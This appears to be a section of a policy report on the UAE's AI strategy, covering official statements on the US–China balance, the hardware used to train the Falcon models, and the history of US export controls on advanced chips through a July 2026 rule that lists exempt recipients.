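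The government extended the policy beyond G42 in September 2024. Hussain reports in *After ditching Chinese funding, UAE forges AI alliance with US* that, under principles agreed with the United States, state-owned Emirati technology companies will avoid partnerships with Chinese AI firms that Washington has flagged as security concerns. On 14 January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, a group led by the US State Department that covers AI, critical minerals and supply chains. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom are also members. In *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality*, Almheiri (2026) names G42, its subsidiary Core42 and the investment company MGX among the Emirati institutions at the group's second summit that June, but does not mention ATRC.

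### What other officials say

Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, has been the bluntest. "We are not hedging," he said in May 2026. "We are not diversifying away." He presents this as a choice the country has made and is now "doubling down on" (Al Otaiba, 2026, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*). Al Olama had predicted "complete alignment" with the United States on AI in June 2024.

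Both were speaking about AI or American technology, but the UAE's relationship with China is much wider. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, with non-oil trade of $82 billion in 2023 by Emirati figures. The two countries' air forces held a joint exercise in Xinjiang in July 2024, and the state telecoms company e& continued to work with Huawei. One senior strategist told the CSIS researchers that Emirati policymakers regard a complete break with China as "anathema". In April 2026 Sheikh Khaled, the crown prince and vice chairman of the AI council on which Al Bannai sits, went to Beijing to meet President Xi Jinping.

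China has also tried to win back business in AI. A foreign ministry official told the researchers that Beijing was putting heavy pressure on the UAE to move away from the United States in strategic technology. According to the study, Huawei and the Chinese government were reportedly citing American delays over chips as proof that Washington was an unreliable partner. The UAE embassy helped arrange the researchers' meetings, and Emirati officials who wanted chips had a reason to tell American visitors about Chinese pressure. But Huawei was a top-level sponsor of GITEX, Dubai's big technology fair, in October 2024, which suggests that it had not given up on the market.

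Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister responsible for advanced technology, described the policy differently from Al Otaiba. In November 2024 he said that the countries that manage best between the two powers "get the most out of the opportunities". In May 2025, *‘Boil the ocean’ vs. ‘fry the fish’* (Schwartz, 2025) still described the UAE as neutral between them. That remained a fair description of its trade, but no longer of its policy on chips and data centres.

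### Praising a Chinese model while using American hardware

Al Bannai's enthusiasm for DeepSeek is compatible with this position. TII could learn from R1 without breaking the principles of September 2024, because anyone can download the model and study it without partnering with DeepSeek. American companies also used R1. Microsoft offered it on its Azure cloud service, and Nvidia said that the model ran very well on its systems, according to The National. TII trained Falcon on Amazon's cloud.

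Not saying whether the UAE sides with the United States or China also suits Al Bannai's job, because he wants governments with very different relations with Washington to adopt Falcon, and they may prefer a supplier who doesn't talk like an American ally. Al Olama told Axios in 2023 that he wanted the UAE to become the leading technology supplier to the Global South, in competition with China. That makes DeepSeek a rival as well as an inspiration, since governments looking for a free model can now choose a very good Chinese one.

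Emirati officials repeatedly told the CSIS researchers that they were willing to break with Chinese AI mainly because they believed American technology was better. Xiao had said much the same of G42's Chinese partners in 2023: "they're not leaders in this domain." DeepSeek made it harder to say that Chinese models were worse, which is part of what Al Bannai was celebrating, but China still could not match the quality or quantity of chips that the United States offered. If Chinese chipmakers catch up, the UAE will have less reason to keep its promise to Washington, and Al Bannai will have less to retract than Al Otaiba.

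## Access to advanced chips under US export controls

Al Bannai does not appear to have commented publicly on US export controls or on how the UAE should obtain the chips it wants. His closest remarks are about needing fewer chips. When TII released Falcon 2 in May 2024, he said the model had done better than "a lot of the bigger guys" "at a fraction of their compute and a fraction of their team size", according to OODA Loop's *UAE Releases New Falcon AI Model to Challenge Meta, OpenAI* (2024). The Express Tribune's *UAE releases new AI model to compete with big tech* quotes him saying "we can still punch way above our weight".

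People other than Al Bannai speak publicly for the UAE on chips. When the United States licensed a large sale to G42 in November 2025, Inc. Arabia's *The UAE's G42 Receives US Approval for Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chip Exports* carried statements from Peng Xiao of G42 and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, secretary general of the AI council on which Al Bannai sits. Ambassador Al Otaiba announced the first delivery. This division makes sense because G42 buys the chips and diplomats negotiate for them, but it means that Al Bannai's view of the controls is not publicly known.

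### The hardware behind Falcon

The "4,000 powerful computer chips" that Perrigo (2024) mentioned were Nvidia A100s, which TII rented in Amazon's cloud. Almazrouei and colleagues say that TII used up to 4,096 of them for Falcon 180B. TII chose the cloud over a dedicated supercomputer to save money, and used the 40-gigabyte version of the A100 because it was cheaper and easier to get. The connections between its chips ran at a quarter of the speed of those in the best systems.

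Training needs far more memory than running a finished model. Besides the parameters, the computer has to store the corrections it is making to them and a history of earlier corrections, which brings the total to 20 bytes per parameter instead of two. Falcon 180B therefore needed 3,600 gigabytes, or 90 A100s, to hold one copy. TII cut this to 20 chips by dividing the history among several copies of the model. It used the rest of its chips to train faster. At full size, the cluster ran 64 copies on different text, each spread over 64 chips.

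A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computation. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. Falcon 180B learned from 3.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Almazrouei and colleagues report 43,500 days of work at 10¹⁵ operations per second, which comes to almost exactly the same total. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format that TII used. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 per cent of that peak is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, 4,096 A100s would take about 86 days. The real run probably took longer, because TII started with a smaller cluster and enlarged it during training.

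The November 2025 licence allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, a much newer Nvidia chip with a peak of about 2,500 trillion operations per second in the same format. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips could repeat Falcon 180B's training in about 30 hours. That estimate is optimistic because it is hard to keep so many chips busy on one model of this size, but G42's allocation has nearly 70 times the peak capacity of the cluster that trained Falcon 180B.

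Small models reduce the need for chips. Falcon 7B took about a sixtieth of the computation of Falcon 180B, and its 384 A100s could have done the work in roughly 15 days. Al Bannai's emphasis on efficiency is therefore a workable response to scarce hardware as long as TII is content with small models, but it helps less with the large multimodal model he promised in 2024. More compute also lets a lab repeat its training runs. Almazrouei and colleagues say that training cost too much for them to repeat it and measure how much the results varied.

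TII began training the first Falcon models in December 2022 and finished in the first half of 2023, before the United States required licences for chips going to the UAE. It also rented the chips from Amazon rather than importing them. Falcon's early success is therefore little evidence of whether TII could do the same under export controls. Renting also creates dependence, because the supplier can refuse to renew.

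### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. It gives each sensitive product a classification number and places each country in one or more groups. If the combination of product and destination requires a licence, the exporter must apply for one unless an exception covers the sale. Separate rules on dangerous uses and banned buyers apply even when the country is in a favoured group.

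Until July 2026 the UAE was in Country Group D:4, which BIS uses for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. BIS also used that group to decide where advanced AI chips needed a licence, so the listing affected the UAE's data centres.

A licence lets the US government limit how many chips a buyer receives, require reports on who uses them, and forbid the buyer to give certain customers remote access. If BIS drops the licence, it also loses these conditions.

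### Three years of changing rules

The US began restricting advanced chip sales to the Middle East in 2023. Nvidia needed permission to sell A100s and the newer H100s to some Middle Eastern countries, TRENDS MENA reported in *US blocks Nvidia AI chip sales to Middle East citing China concerns*. That October, the US imposed a wider licence requirement for parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, according to Freifeld's *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments*.

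The United States still approved some sales. Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (September 2024) reported that G42 had received permission to buy Nvidia chips earlier that year. CSIS adds that the US government reportedly licensed H100s for a Microsoft-run facility in late 2024. That autumn, BIS also began allowing data centres to apply to become "validated end users", which could receive chips under a general authorisation without their suppliers applying for individual licences.

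In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers. MEED's *US AI chip restriction impact on GCC uncertain* reports that 18 countries could buy chips without limit, while countries of concern such as Russia were in the bottom tier. The Gulf states were in the middle tier, each capped at about 50,000 chips for 2025 to 2027, though validated companies could get more. The cap would have left TII with plenty of chips to train another Falcon 180B, but it was far too low for G42's plans.

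The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025. David Sacks, its AI adviser, complained that it had "literally restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology", Reuters reported. The withdrawal removed the prospect of a cap, but the older licence requirement remained, so the change did not by itself give the UAE any chips.

Two days later the two governments agreed a framework for technology cooperation and announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the campus, which has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts over 10 square miles, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). The first part, Stargate UAE, has a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, fill a 100-megawatt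 data centre. At that rate, Stargate UAE would need about 350,000 chips and the whole campus about 1.75 million.

G42 already wanted something on this scale in late 2024, when it was building three data centres for Microsoft with a combined capacity of 160 megawatts. It told the CSIS researchers that it hoped for 10 to 100 times the capacity in the Microsoft agreement. The campus would have about 31 times that capacity.

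American companies got their licences first. Microsoft's came in September 2025 under "stringent" safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). The next month, *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, said that BIS had issued licences for Oracle and other American companies, but none for G42. A US official said the licences followed concrete Emirati plans to invest a matching amount in the United States.

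The US approved chip exports to G42 on 19 November, on the condition that the company meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Just Security points out that the 35,000 chips approved were far fewer than the 100,000 a year G42 had sought. Nearly six months later, on 8 May 2026, Al Otaiba announced that the first batch had arrived, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He did not say how many chips it contained.

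### The rule of July 2026

BIS then moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, alongside close American allies in Europe and Asia. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July and appeared in the Federal Register on 14 July.

For most countries, that upgrade would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only the recipients on a new list. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* concluded that the upgrade "does not by itself free up AI chip exports".

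| Recipient in the UAE | Needs a licence for AI chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and Core42 | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No | Includes their subsidiaries |
| MGX | Yes | BIS intends to look favourably on applications |
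| Everyone else | Yes | May apply to join the list |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so a listed company cannot use it to buy chips for an unlisted one.

G42 and Core42 can avoid reapplying if they "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the phrase. Just Security reports an Emirati promise that American investors would own most of G42. If that happens, the UAE's leading AI company will have secured its chips by giving up majority Emirati ownership, which is at odds with the country's goal of technological independence.

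Just Security describes the rule as giving the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology. This is nearly true for G42 until April, although BIS can still block sales over dangerous uses or banned users. Emirati companies in general do not have such access. On 14 July a senior Commerce official told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Framework, so the UAE has a special arrangement rather than a place in a worldwide system. Morgan Lewis expects this arrangement to become the template for other countries.

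### Should the United States sell the chips?

The main security worry is that China will get to use the chips. Smugglers could physically move them, or a Chinese company could rent time on them over the internet. In May 2025 a congressional committee warned that such deals could create "backdoor vulnerabilities" without a formal diffusion rule, according to The National (2025). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was also concerned. The AI company Anthropic defended the Diffusion Framework and described how smugglers had hidden processors.

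Supporters reply that the UAE has accepted unusually close supervision. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a system that could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" about who was using its clusters. The UAE Embassy calls the system the Common Operating Picture and says G42 is piloting it. CSIS also cites a report that contractors for the US Defense Department test the security of the Microsoft-operated data centres.

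Remote access is the more difficult problem. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but must know a lot about a cloud provider's customers to tell who is really using them. The July rule made this harder. Just Security argues that the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres came from export licences, which listed buyers no longer need. The Common Operating Picture might fill the gap if it works, but it is a pilot run by G42 rather than a licence condition that BIS can enforce. The April 2027 deadline probably does more to encourage good behaviour, since G42 has a strong interest in staying on the list.

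The Edge Singapore reported that Chris McGuire, who led chip export policy in the Biden White House, also said the rule would "exacerbate the already extreme supply shortage for AI chips in the US". BIS said the UAE could have the chips without compromising American construction, but did not estimate how many would go there. McGuire's point is strongest for chips that G42 buys for its own use. When Microsoft or Oracle installs chips in Abu Dhabi, an American company still controls the computing power, though the United States loses the data centre.

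The case for selling is that it spreads American technology. If the UAE builds on Nvidia chips and American cloud services, the countries that buy computing from it may do the same, and Huawei loses customers. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the sales as part of a broader "Compute Diplomacy". The case is stronger for supervised sales than for unsupervised ones. China could not make a comparable offer, so the United States had room to insist on conditions, but Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in return for the July rule.

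It also reports that the November approvals came after Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy. The timing gives a future Congress or president a reason to reopen the arrangement, although it does not prove that the purchase influenced the licences. BIS can change a list in much less time than G42 needs to build a campus.

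War has added a risk that companies will decide it is too dangerous to install chips in the UAE. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in 2026, and Just Security wrote in July that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Its model assumed a six-month construction delay, a 10 per cent rise in building costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance costing 0.5 per cent of the investment. Under those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

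### What Emirati officials objected to

Emirati officials largely accepted the reasons for the controls when they met the CSIS researchers in late 2024. One said the United States could not be expected to "shoot itself in the foot" over a technology with military uses. A G42 executive described the company as "just collateral damage" in the competition with China. The executive also supported giving American companies exclusive access to the newest chips for perhaps six months before exports began.

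Officials resented the way Washington applied the controls. One objected that, after years of cooperating with the United States on nuclear power and space, the UAE was "grouped with our crazy neighbors" in D:4, which also included Pakistan and Yemen. Others complained that the rules kept changing and that nobody would tell them what the UAE had to do to earn a better classification. The G42 executive said the cost of compliance was driving customers to less regulated competitors.

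The complaint about instability was fair. Within about 18 months of those meetings, the US had introduced a cap, withdrawn it, issued licences one by one and then replaced many of them with a list. The UAE did leave D:4, but its main AI company has an authorisation that lasts only nine months, which does not give officials the stability they wanted.

### What TII can get

The list does not name TII or ATRC. ATRC may count as a government agency and be able to import chips without a licence. TII's position is less clear, because the exemption excludes state-owned corporations and organisations that receive government grants. If BIS put TII in either category, ATRC could not buy the chips and let TII use them, because TII would be an unlisted end user.

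TII could ask BIS to settle the matter. Under the rule, the Commerce secretary has 30 days to decide on such a request, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. TII could also apply for an ordinary licence, or presumably keep renting from Amazon, which is on the list.

TII has obtained some Nvidia hardware directly. In September 2025 it opened a joint laboratory with Nvidia, and Reuters' *Nvidia and Abu Dhabi institute launch joint AI and robotics lab* says the agreement lets TII use certain "edge" chips for robotics and other research. Edge chips run AI inside machines such as robots. They are useful for TII's work on autonomous systems but cannot replace thousands of data-centre chips for training a large language model.

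The chips in the major announcements are for G42 and the American cloud companies. Al Bannai's institute, TII, may get some of that computing power as a customer or through a government allocation, but none of the published licences reserves any for Falcon. TII would have to compete for it with G42's customers and with American companies that run their own models.
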